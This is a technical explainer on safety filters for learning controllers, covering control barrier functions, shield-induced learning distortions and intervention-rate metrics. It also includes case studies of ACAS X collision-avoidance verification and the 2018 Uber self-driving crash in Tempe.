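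This needs a usable model of the changed environment. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) argues that methods for verifying safety during learning, including shielding, either assume an accurate model or known dynamics, or fail to scale to large problems. Those assumptions are least likely to hold in open-ended settings, where guarantees matter most.

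### Control barrier functions: the smallest change that keeps an action allowed

Zhu and colleagues' shield discards the network's action entirely when it intervenes. A filter based on a *control barrier function* keeps as much of the action as it can. The barrier function *h* measures how much room is left: it is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The filter allows *h* to shrink, but only in proportion to its current size:

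d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive constant that the engineer chooses.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 5 metres from an obstacle and can set its approach speed *u* directly. If the gap is *d*, then *h* = *d* − 5. The gap closes at speed *u*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*u*. With *α* = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

*u* ≤ 0.5(*d* − 5).

At a gap of 9 metres, the robot is 4 metres from the 5-metre line, so the limit is 0.5 × 4 = 2 metres per second. The policy proposes 6 metres per second and the filter executes 2, the closest permitted speed, so they diverge by 4 metres per second. At the proposed speed, the robot would have crossed the line in two-thirds of a second. Instead, after a tenth of a second, the gap is 8.8 metres and the limit has dropped to 1.9. The limit keeps falling as the robot approaches, so the robot slows down smoothly and never crosses the line.

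In two or three dimensions, the filter corrects only the part of the movement that reduces *h* too quickly. If the obstacle is a wall and the policy proposes 6 metres per second forwards and 3 sideways, the filter executes 2 forwards and 3 sideways. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use an explicit formula for this correction. If **v** is the proposed velocity, **a** the gradient of *h*, and *b* = −*αh*, then a proposal with **a**·**v** < *b* becomes

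**v** + (*b* − **a**·**v**)**a**/‖**a**‖².

For the robot moving straight ahead, **a** = −1, *b* = −2 and **v** = 6, so the correction is −4, which gives 2 again. The formula handles one constraint at a time. With several obstacles or robots, the filter generally has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step.

The guarantee also depends on how long the computer holds each speed. If each control step has length Δ*t*, the robot in this example stays behind the line only if *α*Δ*t* is at most 1, so a step can last at most 2 seconds. If the computer held 2 metres per second for 3 seconds, the robot would end up 3 metres from the obstacle.

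Inertia is a more serious difficulty for real robots. A robot moving at 6 metres per second can't drop to 2 instantly, so the filter has to limit acceleration as well, and in some states no available acceleration satisfies the condition. In such cases, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, let their filter break the condition at a penalty. The filter then always returns an action, but without a mathematical guarantee that the action is safe.

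### Masking, replacement and projection

In the terms of Krasowski and colleagues, the barrier filter uses *projection*, and Zhu and colleagues' shield uses *replacement*. For the robot 9 metres from the obstacle, they compare with masking like this:

| Method | What the robot does | Recorded divergence | What the executor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | The policy picks a speed from 0 to 2 m/s | None | All permitted actions, before the policy chooses |
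| Replacement | The fallback acts, for example by stopping | 6 m/s | One safe action |
| Projection | It moves at 2 m/s | 4 m/s | The nearest permitted action |

Masking leaves no record of what the policy would otherwise have done, so a log with no divergence can't show whether the policy would have avoided the danger on its own. Replacement is the easiest to prove safe, because engineers need only one reliable action for each state. Projection usually changes the policy's actions least, but it works best when the permitted actions form a single region without gaps or dents. If a robot could pass an obstacle on either side, two permitted actions might be equally close to the one the policy proposed, and a tiny change in position could make the filter switch sides.

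### How a filter distorts learning

Suppose the policy is still learning while the filter protects the robot. The policy proposes 6 metres per second, the filter executes 2, and the robot moves forward safely. If the training program records the proposed speed with that outcome, the policy learns to treat 6 metres per second as safe at 9 metres. The filter would have produced the same outcome for proposals of 3, 5 or 10 metres per second.

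Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, use the term *action aliasing* for cases where different unsafe proposals lead to the same correction. Many reinforcement-learning programs train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward each action will bring. A perfect critic would value those proposals equally, so the policy would get no signal to propose something safer. The policy can even benefit from proposing too high a speed, because if it always proposes 6, it gets the highest permitted speed at every gap without learning the limit.

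The recorded pairing is false only if the filter is later removed. While the filter stays in place, a proposal of 6 does produce a safe approach. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, treat the filter as part of the environment and prove that training behind it need not reduce final performance. The best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, achieves as much reward as the best safe policy. Their proof requires a perfect filter, one that blocks every action leading out of the largest possible recoverable set and changes nothing else. Practical filters are usually more cautious, and the theorem does not establish how much performance is lost as a result.

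A simple remedy is to record the executed action, so that the data pair 2 metres per second with its real outcome. The policy then learns from true examples. As in Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiment, though, none of them shows what its rejected proposals would have done. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) showed that projection generally disrupts Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. It also gave simple corrections for Q-learning and for methods that adjust the policy directly.

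Another remedy is to penalise interventions, preferably in proportion to the square of the correction. Proposing 6 then incurs a penalty of 16 and proposing 3 a penalty of 1, which pushes the policy towards 2. Markgraf and colleagues found that such penalties often helped, but on one pendulum task large penalties made performance much worse. A heavily penalised policy may learn to stay away from the boundary even when the task requires going near it.

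### What happens when the filter is removed

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, and tested each with and without its filter. They concluded that agents "sometimes" come to depend on it. In one set of two-dimensional docking tests, agents trained behind a filter without penalties succeeded in 92% of attempts with the filter and 34% without it. Agents trained with penalties succeeded in 73% and 46%. In the matching three-dimensional tests, penalised agents did about as well with the filter (89%) as without it (92%). The pendulum agents never failed, with or without the filter.

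The results varied between agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training, so a single successful agent is poor evidence that a training method avoids dependence on the filter. The agents that were most reliable when run without a filter had also trained without one and had been penalized for breaking the rules. Training this way is acceptable in a simulator, but on a real spacecraft, breaking the rules could cause a crash.

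Yang and colleagues separated the effects of the filter and the penalty in 2025. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles and tested it in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

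A policy trained with a filter but no penalty did worse when run without the filter than a policy that had never had one. Nearly all of the improvement in unfiltered runs came from the penalty, since adding a filter to training with the penalty raised success by less than one percentage point. The filter did, however, prevent collisions while the robot was learning.

The penalty worked less well when several robots shared the space. Gadipudi and colleagues tested Yang and colleagues' method with three robots and four obstacles. In the harder simulations, where the robots had inertia, they collided in 44% to 67% of episodes and rarely reached their goals. Every route through a crowded space passes near something, so a penalty for approaching obstacles also discourages useful movement.

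Gadipudi and colleagues also made the filter itself a teacher. They generated artificial states in which robots were about to collide, computed what the filter would do in each, and trained the policy to copy it. Ordinary filtered training contains few such states, because the filter prevents them. After training with three robots, they removed the filter and also tried the policies on 16 robots without retraining:

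| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from proposed actions | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning from executed actions | 8.0% | 100% |
| Executed actions and copying the filter | 0% | 7% |
| Copying the filter only | 0% | 2% |

Learning from executed actions helped greatly in familiar conditions, but the recorded action may not explain the whole difference because the two methods also used different learning algorithms. In the crowded test, copying the filter made the larger difference. Copying alone produced the fewest collisions, but only 92.6% of robots reached their goals, compared with 99.6% for the combined method.

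Gadipudi and colleagues removed the filter because it was slow and needed every robot's position and proposed action. For 20 robots, one calculation took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available. The trained policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot and needed only local observations. Without the filter, however, each new policy needs its own safety evidence. In 1,800 simulated episodes across six settings, robots using local observations never collided. If all the episodes had carried the same risk, that result would still be consistent with a collision rate of about one in 600. The researchers also prove a bound on the collision probability, but it applies to robots without inertia and assumes that the training states adequately represent those the robots will meet.

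*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter in training and operation, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. Adding a filter that the policy never trained with is less dangerous than removing one it did train with, but it can still reduce performance. In *FAITH* (2026), policies that had not trained through the filter earned less reward because they had not adapted to its corrections. That filter is itself learned, and a new policy trained behind a fixed copy of it achieved safety rates of 99.98% and 100% in two environments. These results are strong test evidence, but not proof, that a filter can be reused.

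### The intervention rate as a measure of divergence

The *intervention rate* is the share of decisions in which the executor changes the policy's action. It is easy to record and shows which component is in control. In one pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the safety override acted on 80.6% of steps, so the learned policy contributed little.

The intervention rate ignores the size of each correction. If one filter changes 1% of actions by 4 metres per second and another changes 10% by 0.1 metres per second, the second has ten times the intervention rate but only a quarter of the average divergence. Hobbs and colleagues therefore measure the distance between the desired and actual inputs, or add it up over time.

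Engineers often hope to see the rate fall during training, but a fall is ambiguous. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are unsafe, *m* the share of those that the filter misses, and *f* the share of safe proposals that it changes unnecessarily. The intervention rate is

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose that at first 2% of proposals are unsafe, and the filter catches all of them but also changes 1% of safe proposals. The intervention rate is about 3%. If training halves the number of unsafe proposals, the rate falls to about 2%. The rate also falls to about 2% if the policy stays the same but the filter starts to miss half of the unsafe proposals, and the robot then carries out one unsafe action in every hundred. A filter that fails to detect the obstacle at all would let the robot approach at 6 metres per second without recording any interventions.

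The intervention rate can also fall because engineers have found a better proof. Zhu and colleagues described the pendulum's invariant with higher-degree polynomials, which can enclose more of the safe states. Moving from degree 4 to degree 8 cut interventions from 40,542 to 30,787, although both shields were proved safe. The same change in a self-driving benchmark cut interventions by only 4% and raised the extra running time from 7% to 27%.

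A disagreement is just as hard to interpret on its own. Mitsch points out in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that when a critic and a formal safety boundary disagree, either the critic is too optimistic or the boundary is too cautious. To find out why the intervention rate has fallen, engineers can replay the old and new policies' proposals through one fixed filter to see whether the policy has changed. They can also test the current filter on proposals they know to be unsafe and count how many it misses. They should also check completed tasks, since a robot that never moves has an intervention rate of zero.

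## ACAS X: comparing an optimised collision-avoidance table with proved safe regions

A filter compares the policy's action with a proved rule while the machine is running. Analysts can also make this comparison before deployment, for every state in a large grid. They report the disagreements to the engineers, and the deployed policy runs without the proved rule. Analysts did this for ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to prevent mid-air collisions.

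ACAS X is the intended successor to TCAS, a system that large passenger aircraft must carry. Both give the pilot instructions, called advisories, about how fast to climb or descend, but not about turning. The aim is to prevent a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Engineers call the aircraft carrying the system the *ownship* and the other aircraft the *intruder*.

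### How the table chooses an advisory

The policy in ACAS X is a table of scores that the system uses to choose its advisories. Engineers computed the table in advance from a probabilistic model of how two aircraft might climb, descend or turn, with and without an advisory. The model penalises near collisions heavily. It also applies a small penalty to each advisory, because pilots would not accept a system that kept interrupting them.

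The computer fills in the scores by dynamic programming. An action's score is its immediate penalty plus the average score of the states that may follow, assuming the best action in each. The computer repeats the calculation until the scores settle. The score for giving no alert therefore includes the option to alert a second later.

Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near collision and 5 for an advisory (these numbers are invented). If the chance of a near collision is 0.3% with silence and 0.1% with an advisory, the average penalty is 3 points for silence and 6 for the advisory, so the system stays silent. If the chance with silence is 3%, the average penalty for silence is 30 points and the advisory is better. The best-scoring choice can therefore carry a small risk that a proof of safety would rule out.

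In flight, the aircraft's state usually falls between grid points. The software takes a weighted average of the scores at the surrounding points and picks the advisory with the highest result. It sometimes adjusts the scores for factors outside the model, such as how close the aircraft is to the ground.

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) studied run 13, a version whose table consisted of two sub-tables with 698,819 and 38,053,125 interpolation points. Like a neural network, the table is hard to verify because its behaviour comes from millions of optimised numbers. The researchers worked with the development team and planned to prove which advisories are safe in which states without looking at the table, then compare the table with the results.

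### The safe region of one advisory

For their proof, Jeannin and colleagues assumed that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed, and that the system knows all positions and speeds exactly. They also assumed that the pilot begins to comply with an advisory within 5 seconds, changing vertical speed at no less than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity (about 8 feet per second squared). When ACAS X strengthens an earlier advisory, these assumptions become 3 seconds and at least a third of gravity.

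Two aircraft are flying head-on, 10,000 feet apart and closing at 500 feet per second. The intruder is level, and the ownship is descending at 25 feet per second when it receives the advisory "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" (25 feet per second). If the pilot reacts at once, but as gently as the model allows, the ownship sinks another 39 feet, regains its starting height after about 6 seconds and then climbs steadily. The aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally from second 19 to second 21. By second 19 the ownship is 320 feet above its starting height, so the advisory is safe if the intruder began less than 220 feet above that height.

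A pilot who climbs harder only gains more room. The gentlest permitted path is therefore enough to define the *safe region*, the set of states in which the advisory prevents a near collision however the pilot complies. If *v* is the ownship's vertical speed, *u* the advised speed and *a* the minimum acceleration, with speeds measured relative to the intruder, the height gained after *t* seconds is

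*vt* + *at*²/2 while the aircraft is still accelerating, and

*ut* − (*u* − *v*)²/(2*a*) once it has reached the advised speed.

A state is in the safe region if, at every future moment, the aircraft are more than 500 feet apart horizontally or the path being checked is more than 100 feet above the intruder. For crossing paths, a change of coordinates gives an equivalent head-on encounter with a smaller radius. For example, if the aircraft would pass 300 feet apart horizontally, the radius shrinks from 500 feet to 400.

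The pilot's 5-second delay makes a large difference because the model lets the pilot accelerate the wrong way during that time, at up to a third of gravity. In the worst case, the ownship in the example is still almost 580 feet below its starting height at second 19. The same advisory is then provably safe only if the intruder began at least about 680 feet below the ownship.

Jeannin and colleagues proved their safety theorem in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The theorem requires that an encounter start in the safe region of the current advisory, and that the system issue a new advisory only if the state lies in that advisory's safe region. Under these conditions and the model's assumptions, a near collision never happens, however many advisories the system issues and however the pilot chooses to comply. In Simplex terms, all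 states in these safe regions are recoverable, and the fallback is a pilot who follows the advisory.

A definition that refers to every future moment is convenient in a proof but slow to check billions of times. Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out the region's boundary by hand as a series of parabolas and straight lines, which can be checked with simple arithmetic, and proved that this description is equivalent to the original definition. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses the two descriptions as a test case for transferring a safety proof from one version of a model to another.

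### Checking 648 billion states

The theorem does not cover ACAS X itself, because the table was optimised without reference to the safe regions. To find out how often the two agree, Jeannin and colleagues checked every combination of grid values, a total of 648,591,384,375 states. The grid has 187 relative speeds, 37 angles, 101 horizontal distances, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 45 height differences and 33 possibilities for the previous advisory and whether the pilot was following it.

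They called a state a *counterexample* only if the table's advisory failed the check and another advisory would have passed. If no advisory passed, they called the state unresolvable. For example, when two aircraft are head-on at the same height and already too close, every advisory fails, so the failure does not show a fault in the table.

Counterexamples made up 15.2 billion states (2.3%) with a pilot delay of 3 seconds and 15.6 billion (2.4%) with no delay. The remaining 97.7% and 97.6% include unresolvable states as well as safe ones, so they overstate how often the table's advice was provably safe. The grid weights rare and common encounters equally, so these percentages are not probabilities.

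In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) counted counterexamples and unresolvable states separately for the roughly 196 billion states in which no advisory was already in force. About 15 billion (nearly 8%) were counterexamples, and another 10 to 13 billion, depending on the assumptions about the pilot, were unresolvable.

In one counterexample from 2015, the aircraft were flying head-on, 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second. The intruder was 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the ownship was climbing at the same rate. Without advice, they would have reached the same height after 12 seconds, still 1,840 feet apart horizontally. By the time they came within 500 feet horizontally, the ownship would have been more than 700 feet above the intruder.

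The table's advisory was "do not climb". If the pilot obeyed immediately, the ownship would level off about 155 feet above its starting height, and the intruder would descend towards it. The advisory would have created a new danger, leaving the aircraft only 67 feet apart in height when they met after 22 seconds.

The table's inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing were a major cause, and the developers began improving that part of the system. They had also found a very similar case independently through simulation, so ordinary testing could detect this kind of fault too. The exhaustive comparison covered more cases and produced billions of counterexamples, which the analysts could use to build stress tests for the full system.

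### Why a mismatch need not be an error

When the analysts ran some of these counterexamples through the full system, ACAS X resolved many of them by issuing another advisory later. The 2015 check had required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it for ever. The designers considered this too strict. Early in an encounter there is often time to give mild advice, or none, and strengthen it only if the aircraft keep converging. The table's penalty on advisories encourages this behaviour.

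In 2016, Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second set of regions. They called an advisory *safeable* if it is already safe or a later advisory can still make it safe. Under this test, the number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, even though the test covered more states.

The remaining cases are more worrying. In one, both aircraft were descending, 1,500 feet apart and closing slowly, with a height difference of 300 feet. The table advised maintaining the descent. Even the strongest later advisory would come too late for a pilot who took 5 seconds to follow the first one and kept following it until second 7. The ownship was already descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the system can't command more than 2,500. An initial advisory not to descend would have allowed a safe outcome.

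The number of counterexamples is a poor measure of how good the table is, because it leaves out states in which no advisory is provably safe. These states count as unresolvable, and there are more of them when the pilot reacts slowly. With almost no stray acceleration by the pilot, the number of counterexamples therefore fell from 266 million when the pilot reacted at once to 32 million when the pilot took 5 seconds, even though the delay did not improve the advice.

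Some mismatches also come from the model. Real aircraft often level off instead of continuing to climb or descend quickly, and the regions are deliberately cautious. The comparison also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes after the table lookup.

Agreement between the table and the proved safe regions does not prove that the table is safe. Jeannin and colleagues compared the two only at the grid points, and called this a thorough test of the table, not a verification. Between grid points, averaging the scores can produce an advisory that is not the best choice at any surrounding point. The check also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft, which real sensors don't provide.

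Rules outside the table can matter as much as the scores in it. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided in Washington. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the jet's TCAS worked as designed, but its altitude limits kept it from issuing an instruction to climb or descend. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated, concluded that newer versions of ACAS X, including a helicopter version still in development, could have significantly reduced the risk. In simulations described in the NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), fitting the helicopter with that version cut the risk of a near collision by more than half, with the jet's altitude limits unchanged. The NTSB has since objected that a bill in Congress would only require the FAA to evaluate whether lowering such limits in ACAS X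 is feasible.

### Intruders that manoeuvre

The assumption that the intruder flies straight is hard to defend, since its pilot may also be trying to avoid a collision. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game between two players who decide independently. The proof allows for the worst choice within the intruder's physical limits, because a confused pilot may do the wrong thing even without trying to collide.

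In the version with vertical manoeuvres, the ownship's pilot must commit to an acceleration, but the intruder may then change its own any number of times. ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the ownship cannot respond to each change. The winning strategy is to add the intruder's greatest possible acceleration to the minimum the advisory requires. If both are a quarter of gravity, the ownship needs half. Its acceleration relative to the intruder is then always at least a quarter of gravity, so the original safe region remains valid.

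This guarantee is weaker than the 2015 theorem, under which every response that complies with the advisory keeps the aircraft apart. The theorem for the game guarantees only that a suitable response exists, and a pilot who complied as gently as the advisory allows might not choose it. The ownship must also be more manoeuvrable than the intruder, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft.

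Cleaveland and colleagues handled limited horizontal manoeuvres in a separate model. The proofs grow quickly as the models become more detailed. The proof for the simplest model, in which the intruder flies straight, had 163 steps and took 18 seconds to check. The proof for the model that combined vertical manoeuvres with later corrective advisories had 2,782 steps and took 23 minutes.

### Using the regions in flight

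After the 2015 comparison, Jeannin and colleagues discussed three ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X. Engineers could penalise unproved advisories while computing the table, replace them in flight as a shield would, or lower their scores just before the system chooses.

In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues tried the last option on the next version, run 14. They built a safety controller with a library of seven plans, each of one or two advisories, such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute, then at 2,500". Once a second, the controller applies the Simplex test and leaves ACAS X in control if at least one plan would still be provably safe at the next decision. Otherwise it changes the scores to favour an advisory that starts a safe plan. When no plan is provably safe, it favours the one with the greatest guaranteed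 vertical separation.

The researchers tested the controller in simulation on encounters chosen because run 14's advice could lead an obedient pilot into a near collision. The controller prevented every near collision as long as the sensor noise stayed within the limits assumed in the proofs. They then set it to expect perfect sensors and gave it the noisy output of ACAS X's own tracking software. With ACAS X alone, about 90% of these encounters led to near collisions, and adding the controller reduced this to about 45%.

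The tracking errors could be large. In one encounter, the estimated horizontal distance grew from 50 feet to 800 within seconds, while the true distance shrank from 600 feet to 500. ACAS X and the controller both used this estimate, so the error affected both. The developers made the tracking more stable in later versions.

On 500,000 encounters typical of US airspace, the controller made little difference:

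| System | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| TCAS | 2.78 |
| ACAS X | 1.69 |
| ACAS X with the safety controller | 1.63 |

The optimised table had cut the risk by 39% compared with TCAS, and the controller reduced the remaining risk by 3.6%. Kouskoulas and colleagues concluded that the dangerous states they targeted are too rare in this sample to affect the average much. An average over typical traffic would therefore not have revealed the fault that the exhaustive comparison found. The hand-picked encounters don't show how often a real aircraft would need the controller.

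### When two advisers disagree

ACAS X does not satisfy the no-bypass condition, because the pilot flies the aircraft and may follow someone else's instructions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice, as Jeannin and colleagues recount.

When both aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system, the systems can coordinate so that one pilot climbs while the other descends. This works only if both pilots obey. If the pilot told to climb instead follows a ground controller's instruction to descend, both aircraft descend, even though either the systems' plan or the controller's might have worked if both pilots had followed it. The pilots have only seconds to act and can't see how the system or the controller reached its decision, so they need to know before the flight which instruction takes priority.

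## Conflicting brake commands in automated cars: Tempe 2018 and parallel driving stacks in 2026

Two automated systems can also issue conflicting commands, and in a car there may be no time for a person to choose between them. In 2018, Uber was testing self-driving software in Volvo cars that came with automatic emergency braking. The brakes had no rule for handling commands from both systems, so Volvo's emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was on. On the evening of 18 March, one of these cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

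The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the inattention of Uber's safety driver, who was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. The missing priority rule did not cause the crash by itself, but NTSB investigators concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

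### Why Volvo's emergency braking was off

Volvo's City Safety system warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. It was active when a person drove the car and switched off automatically when Uber's software took over. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to set this up.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the two companies considered the systems incompatible for two reasons. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also could not assign priority if both systems sent braking commands.

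For braking alone, a simple priority rule is to apply the stronger command. If one system commands braking at 2 m/s² and the other at 8 m/s², the car brakes at 8 m/s². The drawback is that the car then brakes for both systems' false alarms. The rule also doesn't determine what to do when one system commands braking and the other commands steering.

Uber's software was the policy, and City Safety could have acted as a simple executor that overrode it by braking. With City Safety off, the only independent fallback was the safety driver. Neither system was formally verified, so the crash is not evidence about how well formal verification protects people. It was a failure of arbitration, because the designers avoided a conflict between the two systems by disabling one of them.

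### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded that object's previous positions. It predicted that an object of unknown type would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

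The NTSB reconstructed what happened from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
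| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; plan to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer round it; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | Safety driver turns the wheel |

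The sensors detected the woman from about 350 feet away. The software then lost track of her sideways movement because each new classification erased her earlier positions. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company's safety drivers reported occasionally meeting people crossing between junctions, so the situation wasn't unusual.

When the software finally detected the emergency, another set of rules kept it from braking hard. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking at more than 7 m/s², or a change in braking (*jerk*) faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The delay also gave the safety driver a chance to take over, but the car did not alert her when it began. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms could make the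 car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily.

After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision within its limits on braking and jerk. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would make the collision less severe.

Removing the delay alone would therefore have changed little except the timing of the alarm. The jerk limit was also a problem, because at 5 m/s³ the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up from zero to 7 m/s², and the car was 1.2 seconds from impact. Judging by the recorded speeds, it was then about 22 metres away. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within both limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

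### What Volvo's system might have done

Volvo simulated 20 versions of the encounter, varying the woman's walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. City Safety would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 versions, the car avoided her without any action by the driver. Slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so the car didn't need to stop completely. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

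These results are probably optimistic. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the woman walked in a straight line at a constant speed. City Safety's specifications also suggest a smaller benefit. The system could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian, which would leave a car that began braking at 43 mph still moving at 15 mph.

But physical tests support the general conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same model of car at the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded more cautiously that City Safety might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

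If both systems had been on, they would probably have disagreed. At 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software planned to steer to the right of what it had classified as a stationary object. A tenth of a second later, City Safety would have started braking. The woman was walking from left to right, so Uber's plan would have steered the car the way she was going. Braking was the better choice, partly because it depended less on predicting where she would be. A priority rule that covered only the brakes would have left Uber's software in control of the steering.

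### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It now left City Safety on and had moved its own radars to a different frequency. Uber also worked with Volvo on a rule for which system takes priority when both command emergency braking. The NTSB reports only that the choice depends on the circumstances, which leaves open whether Uber's software could ever overrule City Safety when City Safety was right.

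Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. The software also now kept an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, from about 88 metres away, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Most of this improvement came from better recognition and prediction, so the priority rule would hardly have been needed. But Uber's engineers knew about this crash when they made the changes, so the replay is weak evidence about encounters they hadn't seen.

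Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms at speeds of up to 25 mph. That result may not hold at 45 mph. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph. At the higher speed, the software has to assess hazards from further away and predict their movements further ahead, which creates more opportunities for error.

### False braking and missed braking

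Uber had reason to worry about false alarms, but its remedy was dangerous. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that missed objects are a bigger concern. Braking for an object that isn't there makes the ride uncomfortable but doesn't cause a crash as long as the drivers behind keep a safe distance. A car that fails to brake for a real object may hit it.

An unnecessary emergency stop can injure people because drivers don't always keep a safe distance, but a brief false alarm is mostly a nuisance. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), 20 metres apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car brakes to a stop and the other driver then brakes equally hard, they collide, because they would need a gap of more than 30 metres to avoid it. If the front car instead brakes at 7 m/s² but releases the brakes after half a second, the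 gap has shrunk by only about 4 metres when the other driver reacts.

According to Uber's records, its test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the one in Tempe. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't report how many followed unnecessary braking, so these figures don't show how dangerous false alarms were.

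Engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, treat both errors as safety problems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) call them "misses" and "ghosts". *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which draws on BMW's work on an automated car, also sets a separate safety requirement for false braking.

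The choice can be written as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *M* the harm from failing to brake for a real hazard, and *F* the harm from braking unnecessarily. Braking is better if

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*.

If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the car should brake once *p* exceeds about 1%. Most of its emergency braking could then be unnecessary, even though each decision was sensible given the information available. Waiting may improve the estimate of *p*, but it leaves the car less distance to brake. At 43 mph, Uber's car travelled about 19 metres during its one-second delay.

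### How a third channel helps

If a car with two braking systems brakes when either one requests it, it misses fewer hazards than it would with one system but has more false alarms. The reverse happens if it brakes only when both request it. With two systems and a yes-or-no decision, a disagreement doesn't show which system is wrong.

A third system can break the tie. Suppose each system, or channel, makes the wrong decision once in 1,000 situations, and their errors are independent. The table shows the expected errors per million situations of each kind:

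| Rule for braking | False braking, when no hazard exists | Missed braking, when a hazard exists |
|---|---|---|
| One channel decides | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two requests it | about 2,000 | 1 |
| Both of two request it | 1 | about 2,000 |
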